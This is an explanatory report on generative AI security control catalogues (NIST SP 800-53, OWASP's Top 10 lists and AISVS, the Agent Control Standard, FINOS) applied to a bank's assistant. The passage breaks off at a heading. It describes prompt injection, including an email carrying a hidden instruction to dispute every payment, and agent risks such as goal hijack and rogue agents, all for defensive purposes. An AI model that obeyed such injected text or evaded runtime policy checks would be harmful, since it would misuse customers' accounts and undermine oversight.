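# Control catalogues for securing generative AI systems and how they map onto one another

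## What is a security control catalogue, and why does generative AI need its own?

A security control catalogue is a published, numbered list of safeguards for information systems. An organisation chooses the safeguards that suit its systems, and an auditor then checks the systems against them. The best-known general catalogue is SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its fifth revision, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is 492 pages long and covers safeguards as varied as staff vetting, encryption and the physical protection of buildings. The catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for private companies.

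Since 2024, industry bodies, certifiers, cloud vendors and standards groups have published further catalogues for generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt. Others have published risk lists, which describe what can go wrong but do not set requirements. The most widely known come from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. These documents overlap a good deal, but each has its own numbering and vocabulary, so an organisation that has to satisfy several of them needs a mapping, a record of which items in one document relate to which items in another. A mapping also shows gaps, where one document requires something that another does not.

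### How a catalogue entry works

A risk is something that may go wrong, weighed by its likelihood and the harm it would do. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that reduces a stated risk and that somebody can check. A control objective is the result a control must achieve, whatever the method.

In account management, for example, the risk is that an attacker gets in with valid credentials. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, says this is easier than "hacking" and that such credentials are often available through accounts that still work after their owner has left, forgotten test accounts, and shared accounts unchanged for years. A suitable objective would be that only people with a current need for access hold a working account. The controls are whatever the organisation does to achieve this, such as comparing the account list with the payroll every week.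 In practice, the word "control" is used more loosely. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) accepts it as a name for both the safeguard itself and the text that sets out the safeguard's objective and the requirements for assessing it.

SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families. Account management is AC-2, the second control in the Access Control family. Its main text has twelve lettered parts. The organisation must define which account types it allows and prohibits, assign account managers, require approval for new accounts, monitor their use, and notify the managers when a user leaves or changes job. Part j reads "Review accounts for compliance with account management requirements", followed by a blank in square brackets for the frequency. AC-2 has ten such blanks. The values the organisation fills in become part of the control, and the auditor assesses the completed text.

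Two organisations can therefore both comply with AC-2 even if one reviews its accounts every week and the other once a year. NIST warns against assuming that two controls are the same because their identifiers match. Some authorities narrow the difference by filling in the blanks themselves. The US Department of Education did so for its own systems in its *Information Technology (IT) Access Control (AC) Standard* (2025). FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, does so for suppliers. For example, one control forbids certain software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, and leaves a blank for the software it covers. FedRAMP's *Access Control* fills that blank with any software except what the supplier has explicitly documented.

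AC-2 has a main text, a discussion, a list of 28 related controls, and a series of enhancements that add to the control or strengthen it. AC-2(3), for example, sets a time limit for disabling accounts that have expired, are idle or no longer belong to anyone. An organisation cannot adopt an enhancement without the control it belongs to. The enhancements are numbered 1 to 13, but only 12 are in force because NIST withdrew the tenth. NIST does not reuse numbers, so an old reference in a mapping never points to a new requirement.

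Few organisations need every control in a catalogue, so a baseline provides a ready-made starting selection. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* includes AC-2 in the baselines for Classes B, C and D, adds nine of the control's enhancements at Class C, and adds a tenth at Class D. An overlay goes further and adapts a catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, a group with a common interest can use an overlay to add, change or remove controls, explain how a control applies to a particular technology, and fill in values that controls leave blank. NIST has begun a set of such overlays for AI systems.

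The catalogue also changes. NIST (2025) added material on software updates and patches in release 5.2.0, but the twelve parts of AC-2 kept their 2020 wording, as seen in FedRAMP's copy from May 2026.

### How an auditor checks it

Evidence is the material an assessor uses to judge whether a control works: documents, records, what staff report, and test results. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the assessor judges whether the control is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, contains an assessment procedure for each control. Under its fourth revision, since superseded, the assessor can examine documents and records, interview people, or test a mechanism by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

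*AC*, an unofficial online edition of the access-control family, includes the assessment text for AC-2, which splits the control into 26 statements that the assessor must judge true or false. The requirement to create, enable, modify, disable and remove accounts becomes five statements. The requirement to change a shared account's password when somebody leaves the group becomes two, that the organisation has established a process and that it has implemented it, so a procedure that exists only on paper fails the second. The suggested evidence includes a list of active accounts with their holders' names, a list of recently disabled accounts, and notices of transfers and departures. An assessor can take a few names from the departure notices, look for them among the disabled accounts, and compare the dates with the time limit that the organisation filled in for the control.

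### The parts of a generative AI application

The running example is a bank's customer assistant. It answers questions using the bank's internal documents, reads emails from account holders, and can open a payment dispute, which is a formal request to investigate a payment and perhaps return the money. The bank's software team built it on a cloud platform, using a language model that another company trained.

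The central component is the model weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. They stay fixed during a conversation. The application must send everything else the model works with as text each time it calls the model. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the builder's standing instructions on matters such as tone and permitted topics. The user input follows, which here is a chat message or an email.

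The application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches text from documents, here the bank's fee schedules and dispute rules, and adds it to the model's input so that the model can answer from it. Beforehand, the application splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the application converts it into an embedding too, and adds the passages with the closest embeddings to the input.

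Tools are functions that the model can call. To open a dispute, the model produces a structured request that names the function and supplies the details, and ordinary software then carries out or rejects the request. A model that can call tools and take several steps towards a goal is an agent. Memory is text that the application stores from earlier exchanges and adds to later input. The output is either a reply to the account holder or a request to call a tool.

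| Part | In the bank's assistant | Who owns or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A general-purpose language model | The model provider owns them; the cloud platform runs them |
| System prompt | Standing instructions for the assistant | The bank's software team |
| User input | Chat messages and emails | Account holders write it; the bank's systems deliver it |
| Retrieved documents | Fee schedules, product terms, dispute rules | The bank departments that write them |
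| Embeddings | A searchable index of those documents | The software team builds it; the cloud platform stores it |
| Tools | A function that opens a payment dispute | The software team writes it; the payments department owns the system behind it |
| Memory | Notes from an account holder's earlier conversations | The software team manages it; the cloud platform stores it |
| Output | Replies and tool requests | The bank, which answers for their effects |

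### What general catalogues miss

Much of this is ordinary computing, and ordinary controls apply to it. The assistant needs an account on the payments system, and AC-2 covers service accounts as well as human ones. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the AI overlay project, presents SP 800-53 as a common technical foundation for AI systems, with methods similar to those for any other software. The case for AI-specific catalogues is therefore that existing controls need additions and interpretation, mainly because of how language models handle text, how their output varies, and who runs them.

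Access control in SP 800-53 depends on distinguishing active subjects (users and the processes acting for them) from passive objects (such as files and records), so that rules can set which subjects may access which objects. A language model blurs this distinction because the system prompt, the user's message and the retrieved passages reach it as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with instructions and data mixed together. Special markers can show where each part begins, and training can make a model favour the system prompt, but neither guarantees that the model will keep instructions and data apart. In conventional software, a programmer can pass a database query and a user's typed name through separate channels, which ensures that the database never runs the name as a command. There is no equivalent way to separate the text that a language model reads.

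Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as input and makes it act against its developer's intentions. The text may sit in a document that the application is authorized to open. The attack can work even when every account is valid and every file permission is correct, because the document, which access control treats as a passive object, has supplied an instruction. General catalogues do include content filters. For information that crosses between security domains, one SP 800-53 enhancement, AC-4(14), calls for filters that require "fully enumerated formats" restricting its structure and content. That suits a payment record with a fixed set of fields, but nobody can enumerate the acceptable forms of a letter of complaint. NIST covers attacks specific to machine learning in a separate taxonomy, which *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists as directly related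 to the overlay project.

Language models are harder to audit because their output varies. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the application usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different answers. Developers can reduce the randomness, but small differences in the order of the hardware's calculations may still change the result. Comparing actual with expected behaviour works well for checking that an account is disabled, because a login attempt gives a clear result. A single refusal from a language model is much weaker evidence that a control works, because the model may answer the same request on another attempt.

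If a malicious text has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it succeed. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 attempts without a success. That result applies only to the text, model and settings tested, and an attacker can reword the text. Evidence for an AI control therefore has to include a number of trials and a tolerable failure rate, which the yes-or-no statements for AC-2 do not need.

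The third difficulty is that another company often runs the model and can change it. The provider may replace the weights without changing the service's name, or retire the version that the application's builder tested. General catalogues already cover outside suppliers, and NIST strengthened its coverage of developer testing and software updates in 2025. But an integrity check on an update confirms only that the file is the one the supplier issued. New weights can change the answer to any question even when the application's own code stays the same, so test results from before the update lose much of their value as evidence.

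### Who is responsible for which control

Shared responsibility means dividing controls among the model provider, the platform, the application builder and the customer, which is the organisation that uses the application. In the example, the bank's software team is the builder, and the bank departments that rely on the assistant are the customer.

SP 800-53 classifies controls by who is responsible for them. Someone else operates a common control, and the system inherits its protection. The system's owner is responsible for a system-specific control, and a hybrid control is part common and part system-specific. The locks and guards at the cloud platform's data centre are a common control that the bank inherits. The wording of the system prompt and the permissions of the dispute function are specific to the assistant. Account management (AC-2) is a hybrid control. The platform supplies the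 login system and removes its own departing staff, while the bank decides which of its employees may edit the assistant and removes them when they leave. If the platform's audit report shows AC-2 as satisfied, that result does not cover whether the bank removes its own departing staff.

NIST adds that a reader cannot tell from a control's wording whether it is common, hybrid or system-specific, because that depends on the circumstances. The parties have to agree on which it is. FedRAMP distinguishes three controls relevant to such an agreement. AC-20 covers access to and from external systems, CA-3 covers the documented agreement under which two owners exchange data, and SA-9 covers the external owner's responsibilities, which the agreement would normally record. The bank's agreement with the platform would cover the account holders' emails that pass to the model, and could require the platform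 to give notice before the model changes.

Hybrid controls can fail when it is unclear who is responsible for each part. A platform provider may offer a filter that screens a model's replies for personal data but leave it off until the customer configures it. The provider can truthfully report that the filter exists, but if the bank's software team doesn't know it has to turn the filter on, the assistant will run without it.

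## What does OWASP publish on generative AI, and which parts are controls?

OWASP publishes both risk lists and controls for generative AI. One Top 10 list covers the main risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs), another covers those in agents, and a longer guide covers those for data. The main control catalogue is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which contains 191 requirements that an auditor can check one at a time. The AI Exchange describes both threats and controls, and the Agent Control Standard specifies how software can enforce controls while an agent is running.

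The risk lists also suggest mitigations, which are easy to mistake for requirements. To limit excessive agency, for example, OWASP advises developers to minimise the number of tools, their functions and their permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This advice is useful but doesn't specify how few permissions are few enough, so two auditors could disagree about the same system. OWASP says its Top 10 work is meant to identify and document risks and raise awareness of them. The list contains no requirements for a product to comply with. Even so, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools.

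### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

The current edition is the third. OWASP (2026) dates it 3 August 2026. The definitions below follow Respan's summary of the entries.

| 2026 number and name | 2025 number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | Confidential, regulated or proprietary data reaches a channel that nobody authorised |
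| LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM06 | Surplus functions, permissions or autonomy let faulty output cause damaging actions |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM03 | A model, dataset or platform from outside is compromised or is not what its supplier says it is |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | Someone tampers with training data, retrieved data or the model to change its behaviour |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, degrades the service or lets an attacker copy the model |
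| LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | Wrong or misleading output looks credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage | An outsider extracts or reconstructs text that the application gives the model but does not show the user |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | Flaws in similarity search expose data or let an attacker influence what the search returns |
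| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | Another component uses the model's output without checking it properly |

Some of these risks are similar. If the bank's assistant tells an account holder that a fee is refundable when it is not, that is Misinformation. If its reply contains code that the bank's website runs in the account holder's browser, that is Improper Output Handling, whether or not the reply is accurate. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses differ from Prompt Injection because many of them need no malicious instruction. For example, a search index shared by several companies might return one company's documents to another.

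Hidden Context Exposure is broader than the entry it replaced, covering tool descriptions, developer instructions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt. An SC Media article produced with OWASP reports the advice to assume that outsiders can discover all of this. Developers should therefore keep passwords out of it and not rely on it alone to enforce permissions. If the bank's system prompt forbids disputes above a certain amount, the payments software has to enforce the limit too.

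The 2026 edition added no categories but widened several. For example, Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images and audio, and Improper Output Handling includes insecure code written by AI assistants. Some entries also changed number, so a reference needs the year as well as the number. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is now Unbounded Consumption.

The list's landing page on OWASP's website was briefly out of date. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a close reading published on a Taiwanese IT forum, found that on 12 August the page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the new edition was already on the resources page.

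Eric also describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the risks by their part in an attack. The outer ring holds ways in, the middle ring holds amplifiers, and the centre holds three kinds of harm. The amplifiers are Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and Improper Output Handling, though each can also belong to another ring. For example, an email with a hidden instruction can do more damage if the assistant reading it can open disputes than if it only answers questions. Defenders work outwards from the centre, starting with the harm their organisation can least tolerate. The right order for a bank may therefore differ from OWASP's ranking.

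### How votes and incidents produced the ranking

Earlier editions ranked the risks on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026 the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told ReversingLabs that classifiers identified 6,639 records, or 86%, with enough detail to categorise. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

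The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product, and they did not want one noisy year of data to override that consensus. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for the data to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the data were far apart. The clearest case is Misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh because practitioners ranked it near the bottom but it was near the top in the incident record. The vote and the record agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which stayed second.

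In contrast to misinformation, prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. The weights do not fully explain why it stayed first. If the project had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, an entry that was first in the vote and eleventh on incidents would have scored 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), behind an entry that was second on both, which would have scored 2. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every final position, so the project probably combined scores instead of ranks. A large lead in the vote could then outweigh a low incident score.

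OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the list's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it. The count could also be low because successful attacks are rare, or because leaks that began with an injected instruction were classified as leaks rather than injections. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many attacks were attempted as well as how many succeeded.

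Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, which is a better reason to rank it highly because it does not depend on how many incidents reach a public database. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation lowers the probability of an attack without reducing it to zero.

The people behind the ranking also have commercial interests. Wilson, who led the project with Rock Lambros, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*), and the project's sponsors include other security companies (OWASP, 2026). These interests make the check against outside data more valuable, though they do not show that the ranking is biased.

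A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking. Improper Output Handling fell further than any other entry, from fifth to tenth, even though its scope grew. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

The list mainly recommends assuming that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when they do. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees in principle but worries that companies will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He also said that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own faults. For the bank, that argument is weakest where an action is hard to reverse, because a repair made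 after money has left an account may come too late.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025. Its identifiers begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative.

| Number and name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects what the agent is trying to achieve |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
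| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits the agent's credentials or the permissions that others have delegated to it |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other agent from outside is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent produces or runs code that nobody intended it to run |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious content in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions |
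| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People trust the agent too readily and approve something harmful |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and causes harm |

The LLM list covers models that work as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, describes this as a division between the model layer and the execution layer.

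The boundary is not sharp, and OWASP recommends reading both lists. Suppose an email to the bank contains a hidden instruction to dispute every payment made that month. The instruction's effect on the model is Prompt Injection (LLM01). The agent's new aim falls under Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), and its use of the dispute function falls under Tool Misuse (ASI02). If the function can also issue refunds, which the assistant does not need, that is Excessive Agency (LLM03). One incident can have four labels, so counting labels would exaggerate the number of separate problems. Other entries may not apply. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07), for example, will matter only if the bank adds a second agent.

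The agentic list is also a risk list. It can help the bank decide what to test, but the bank still has to set its own pass mark or take one from a control catalogue.

### The data security risks

OWASP published its guide to data risks, whose entries have the prefix DSGAI, in March 2026. According to OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, the guide is a taxonomy of 21 risks that follows data through a generative AI system, "not a Top 10". OWASP says its scope runs from training data to users' prompts and the model's output.

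The first three entries are Sensitive Data Leakage (DSGAI01), Agent Identity and Credential Exposure (DSGAI02), and Shadow AI and Unsanctioned Data Flows (DSGAI03). Shadow AI is the use of AI tools that an organisation has not approved. For example, securing a bank's own assistant would not stop an employee from pasting account details into a public chatbot. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026) says that data risks come from design as well as coding mistakes, for example from how much information an application gives the model.

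Each DSGAI entry groups its mitigations into three tiers: foundational, hardening and advanced. The tiers suggest an order of work for organisations at different stages, which makes the guide closer to a control catalogue than the Top 10 lists are. But the guide is still organised around risks, and an organisation would have to rewrite the mitigations as checkable statements before an auditor could use them.

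### The AI Security Verification Standard

AISVS consists of such statements. OWASP modelled it on its older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which covers web applications. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters:

1. Training data integrity and traceability
2. Input validation
3. Model lifecycle management and change control
4. Infrastructure, configuration and deployment
5. Access control and identity
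6. Supply chain security for models
7. Model behaviour, output control and safety assurance
8. Memory, embeddings and vector databases
9. Orchestration and agents
10. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data
11. Adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attacks on the model
12. Monitoring, logging and anomaly detection

No single organisation is likely to hold all the evidence. The bank did not train its model, so it cannot inspect the training data and would have to ask the model provider for the chapter 1 evidence. OWASP suggests citing individual requirements when evaluating suppliers, which would let the bank ask for specific evidence before it signs a contract. The bank's own software team can test much of chapters 2 and 9 directly.

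Each AISVS requirement has one of three levels, so a claim to "meet AISVS" is incomplete without the level. Level 1 is the baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, especially those that deal with customers or process personal data. Level 3 is for systems that need to withstand sophisticated attacks, such as those in critical infrastructure and regulated industries. The bank's assistant fits level 2 because it serves customers and level 3 because banking is regulated. OWASP lets the organisation choose a level based on the system's risks, but recommends at least level 2 for most production systems.

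OWASP's *序文*, the standard's preface in a partly translated Japanese edition of a late draft, explains what makes a requirement testable. Every requirement begins with "Verify that". The more important rule is that conformance must be objectively verifiable through testing, inspection or audit, so "Verify that the model is safe" would not be enough. The preface excludes subjective and aspirational guidance. A good requirement therefore identifies something a tester can find and a condition that it either meets or fails.

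This format suits some subjects better than others. An auditor can check whether a log exists by looking for it, but a requirement that a model resist attacks still needs a number of trials and a tolerable failure rate. For each requirement, a companion wiki lists a suggested verification method, the attacks it defends against, and notes on immature tools and open research questions. An auditor should read those notes before treating a pass as strong evidence.

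AISVS deliberately excludes governance, risk assessment methods and the ordinary web security requirements already in ASVS, such as those against SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. The bank could therefore meet every AISVS requirement and still have an insecure login page. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* argues that the standard supplies technical evidence that a governance policy cannot. Beard works for LRQA, which sells AI security testing, but the point is sound, because a board's approval of an AI policy does not show that any safeguard works.

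### One requirement read closely

Requirement C9.4.3, the third in the fourth section of chapter 9, reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule."

"Agent identity credentials" are the keys, tokens or certificates that an agent uses to prove its identity to other systems. In the bank's case, they include the secret that the assistant's software presents to the payments system, but not account holders' passwords.

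To "rotate" a credential means to replace it and retire the old one. The tester has to check both parts, because a thief who holds the old credential can keep using it if it still works. "On a defined schedule" means the organisation must have chosen an interval beforehand. A team that changes the credential whenever somebody remembers would fail, even if the latest change was yesterday. The wording sets no maximum interval, so a monthly schedule and a yearly one could both pass. NIST's AC-2 similarly leaves a blank for how often to review accounts.

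A tester could compare the schedule with the dates of the last few changes, then try to log in to a test system with a retired credential. A single rejected login is clear evidence that that credential no longer works.

The benefit depends on the interval. If a thief steals a credential at a random moment in a 30-day cycle, it will work for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. With a yearly cycle, the average is about six months. This assumes the thief cannot steal the replacement too.

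C9.4.3 does not require a new credential after a suspected theft. Its broader counterpart in SP 800-53, IA-5, calls for new credentials both after a set period and after events that the organisation defines. C9.4.3 also does not limit what the credential allows, so the bank could change it every day and still let the assistant close accounts. Other requirements in chapter 9 address this, including human approval for high-impact actions and runtime authorisation checks, which Beard describes.

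The wording of C9.4.3 would suit any program with its own account, although the preface says that every requirement addresses risks specific to AI systems. A bank that already rotates the credentials of its other software may only need to add the assistant to the existing schedule.

OWASP recommends citing the requirement as v1.0-C9.4.3, because identifiers may change between versions. NIST never reuses a control number, but OWASP does not guarantee this for AISVS.

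### The AI Exchange

The AI Exchange is an online guide to AI security that Rob van der Veer founded at OWASP. It covers all kinds of AI, while the two Top 10 lists focus on language models and agents. A bank could use it to secure both its customer assistant and its fraud detector, which an attacker might try to deceive with carefully altered transactions.

The Exchange groups threats by whether they arise during development, through the input to a working model, or through conventional attacks on the system that runs it. It links the threats to named controls. One of these, least model privilege, limits what a model can do and reach, so that a manipulated model causes less damage. Others, such as keeping less data and monitoring how people use the model, apply to many threats.

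The Exchange contains controls and explains the reasoning behind them at greater length than a one-sentence requirement can. It has no equivalent of AISVS's three levels. A designer can use the Exchange to understand why a safeguard matters, then use AISVS to find a testable requirement.

### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard deals with enforcement. Forkast reports that the security company Zenity originally developed it. Fogel (2026), whose company Pillar Security was a founding contributor, dates the first public version, 0.1.0, to 27 May 2026. OWASP announced in September that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation. In the same release, it highlighted the GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk, which links OWASP's guidance to other frameworks.

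OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose "middleware hooks" and how safety policies work through them. A hook is a point where the platform can pass details of an agent's next step to separate software for a decision. For example, before the bank's assistant opens a dispute, a hook could send the account number and the amount to a policy check, which could block the request if the account does not belong to the signed-in user. Because the check runs outside the model, an email that persuades the model cannot change the check's rule.

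Without a common standard, the bank would have to rewrite its checks whenever it changed agent platforms. The standard is meant to let the bank write a policy once and use it on any platform that supports the hooks. Besides enforcement, the plan includes work on a common format for tracing what agents do and on an inventory of their components, called an agent bill of materials, according to Business Wire.

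The standard provides a way to enforce rules, but the bank must decide what they are. A platform could support every hook even if the bank's policy allowed every request. An auditor would therefore need to examine the policy and test whether the platform enforces it. AISVS can supply some of the requirements to test against, such as human approval for high-impact actions.

Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, which also uses the initials ACS and defines where an agent platform checks policies. If a supplier offers "ACS support", a buyer should ask which of the two it means.

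## What do the control sets written for regulated industries require?

The control sets for regulated industries mainly require an organisation to know which AI systems and models it uses, manage the companies that supply them, and keep evidence that its safeguards work. They are written for organisations that have to satisfy a supervisor, an auditor or a large customer. None of the four main sets is a law.

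| Set | Who wrote it | Standing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINOS AI Governance Framework | Members of a financial open-source foundation | Voluntary | 11 operational and 10 security risks, a group of regulatory risks, and mitigations for them |
| Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | US financial regulators and industry bodies | Voluntary resource released by the Treasury | 230 control objectives |
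| HITRUST AI security assessment | A private certifier | Voluntary, but a customer can demand it in a contract | Up to 44 requirements |
| NIST overlays for SP 800-53 | A US government agency | Guidelines, still unfinished | Five planned use cases |

The sets' sizes are not comparable, because one is measured in risks, another in objectives and a third in requirements. Two of the sets also cover many topics besides security.

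### The FINOS AI Governance Framework

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) is the part of the Linux Foundation that serves the financial industry. In October 2024 it announced the first draft of its framework, written by a group of members interested in AI readiness (FINOS, 2024). The framework is a catalogue of risks with mitigations for each. FINOS also suggests a method for working out which risks matter for a particular use, so a bank does not have to adopt the whole catalogue.

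Version 3, which FINOS (2026) dates 26 October 2026, lists 11 operational risks and 10 security risks, plus a group of regulatory risks. The operational risks range from hallucination and bias to supplier outages, and attackers could exploit some of them. RI-28 covers a compromised agent that corrupts other agents or takes on their privileges. RI-07 includes "denial of wallet", where excessive use of a model runs up costs or slows the service. A security team that read only the security entries would miss both.

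FINOS divides the mitigations into preventive ones, which make a harmful event less likely, and detective ones, which reveal that one has happened or is under way. A rule in the bank's payments software that rejects disputes above a set amount is preventive, and an alert when the assistant opens far more disputes than usual is detective. The bank needs both because a preventive measure can fail without anybody noticing.

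The framework has grown since the draft, although FINOS's figures for its early size differ. In *AI Governance Framework v1 Released*, Eberhardt (2025) counted 34 risks and mitigations in version 1, released in June 2025. When FINOS (2025) announced version 2 in November, it gave the earlier figure as 30. Version 2 added a set of risks for agents.

The growth in outside references is easier to trace. Entries in version 1 referred to seven documents: OWASP's lists for LLM applications and for machine learning, the EU AI Act, the handbook that US bank examiners use, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard for AI management systems, and two NIST publications. FINOS's *Regulatory References* listed 13 before version 3 appeared. The additions include OWASP's agentic list, US guidance on model risk management, and a toolkit from IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators. Two of the 13 are collections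 of Canadian and British rules, so the list covers more than 13 separate documents.

#### The entry on foundation model versioning

RI-05, Foundation Model Versioning, covers unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour that originate outside the application. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like the one behind the bank's assistant. Its provider may retrain it, edit a hidden system prompt, or change the hardware and settings it runs on, and FINOS warns that the provider may not tell its customers. These changes can break integrations, make answers impossible to reproduce, and leave the bank unable to explain decisions to an auditor.

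FINOS treats this separately from RI-06, which covers the normal variation in an unchanged model's answers. It is hard to tell from a single answer which of the two occurred. If the assistant explains a fee correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, the provider may have changed the model, or the same model may have produced a less likely answer.

To distinguish them, the bank needs a fixed set of test questions and a known success rate. If the set has 200 questions and the assistant has an independent 95% chance of answering each correctly, it will average 190 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 3 (the square root of 200 × 0.95 × 0.05). A score of 188 would be unremarkable, but 180 would be strong evidence that something had changed, though it wouldn't show what.

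FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning* entry also covers changes in output that occur when someone rephrases, reorders or lengthens the input. These changes can happen even when the model version stays the same, so controlling the version will not prevent them.

#### The mitigation: version pinning

Version pinning means choosing one fixed version of a model for a live application instead of automatically taking the latest. FINOS's *AI Model Version Pinning* gives this mitigation the identifier AIR-PREV-010, in which PREV stands for preventive. Half of it concerns what to obtain from suppliers:

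- a clear numbering scheme, with notes on what changed in each release
- advance notice of new versions and of the retirement of old ones
- a way to select a particular version when calling the model
- a period in which the customer can stay on its version until it is ready to move
- ideally, somewhere to test a new version before using it for real

FINOS also advises institutions to ask how the supplier tests its releases and to set up a channel for reporting problems. A bank's purchasing staff would have to negotiate most of this before signing a contract. A small bank may have little power to change a large provider's standard terms, but it can still use the list to compare providers.

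The other half concerns the institution's own practices. Several have references to ISO/IEC 42001. The table lists these, with examples of evidence the bank could keep.

| Practice in AIR-PREV-010 | ISO/IEC 42001 reference | Possible evidence at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and record a fixed version for each application | A.6.2.3, A.6.2.5 | An approval record that names the version |
| Test and approve a new version before it replaces the old one | A.6.2.6 | Results from the 200 test questions for both versions |
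| Keep a tested plan for going back to the previous version | A.6.2.5 | The date and outcome of the last rehearsal |
| Record which version produced each output | A.6.2.3 | A log entry for a reply that a customer complained about |
| Document the tools used to manage versions | A.4.4 | A list of the tools and their owners |

FINOS says that an action "supports" or "aligns with" a clause in ISO/IEC 42001. Neither phrase means that the action satisfies the whole clause, so an auditor checking against the standard would still have to read the clause.

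Some of the terms need values before they can be checked. Notice must be "sufficient", and the period for staying on an old version must be "reasonable". Unlike AC-2, AIR-PREV-010 does not mark these values with blanks. One bank could write 90 days into its contract, and another could accept 14.

Pinning protects the bank from faults in a new version but leaves it exposed to any that researchers find in the old one. FINOS says pinning is not a way to avoid upgrades indefinitely. It advises institutions to watch for newly discovered vulnerabilities in the pinned version and for declining performance, which can occur when customers start asking different questions. This monitoring is a detective control, although the mitigation as a whole is labelled preventive.

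The bank's rollback plan also depends on the provider, because the rehearsed procedure will fail if the provider has already retired the earlier version. The retirement notice therefore matters for rollback as well as for the next upgrade.

A separate FINOS catalogue for cloud services makes part of this advice testable. Under its requirement CCC.GenAI.CN07.AR01, an application that calls a foundation model in production must specify an explicit version identifier. FINOS maps the control containing this requirement to AIR-PREV-010. A tester can check the assistant's calls for the identifier much more easily than they can judge whether notice was sufficient.

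But passing that test would not show that the bank had carried out the rest of AIR-PREV-010. The application could name a version but have no rollback plan. The provider could also change the hidden system prompt while keeping the same version identifier. The suggested release notes do not specifically mention system prompts, so the bank should ask about changes to them separately.

FINOS once listed *Lack of foundation model versioning* as a separate risk, number 11. Version 3 has no RI-11 among its operational risks and covers the subject under RI-05. An edition of AIR-PREV-010 from before version 3 cites RI-11 as a risk that pinning reduces, so anyone who copied that reference into a mapping should check it against the current catalogue.

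### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

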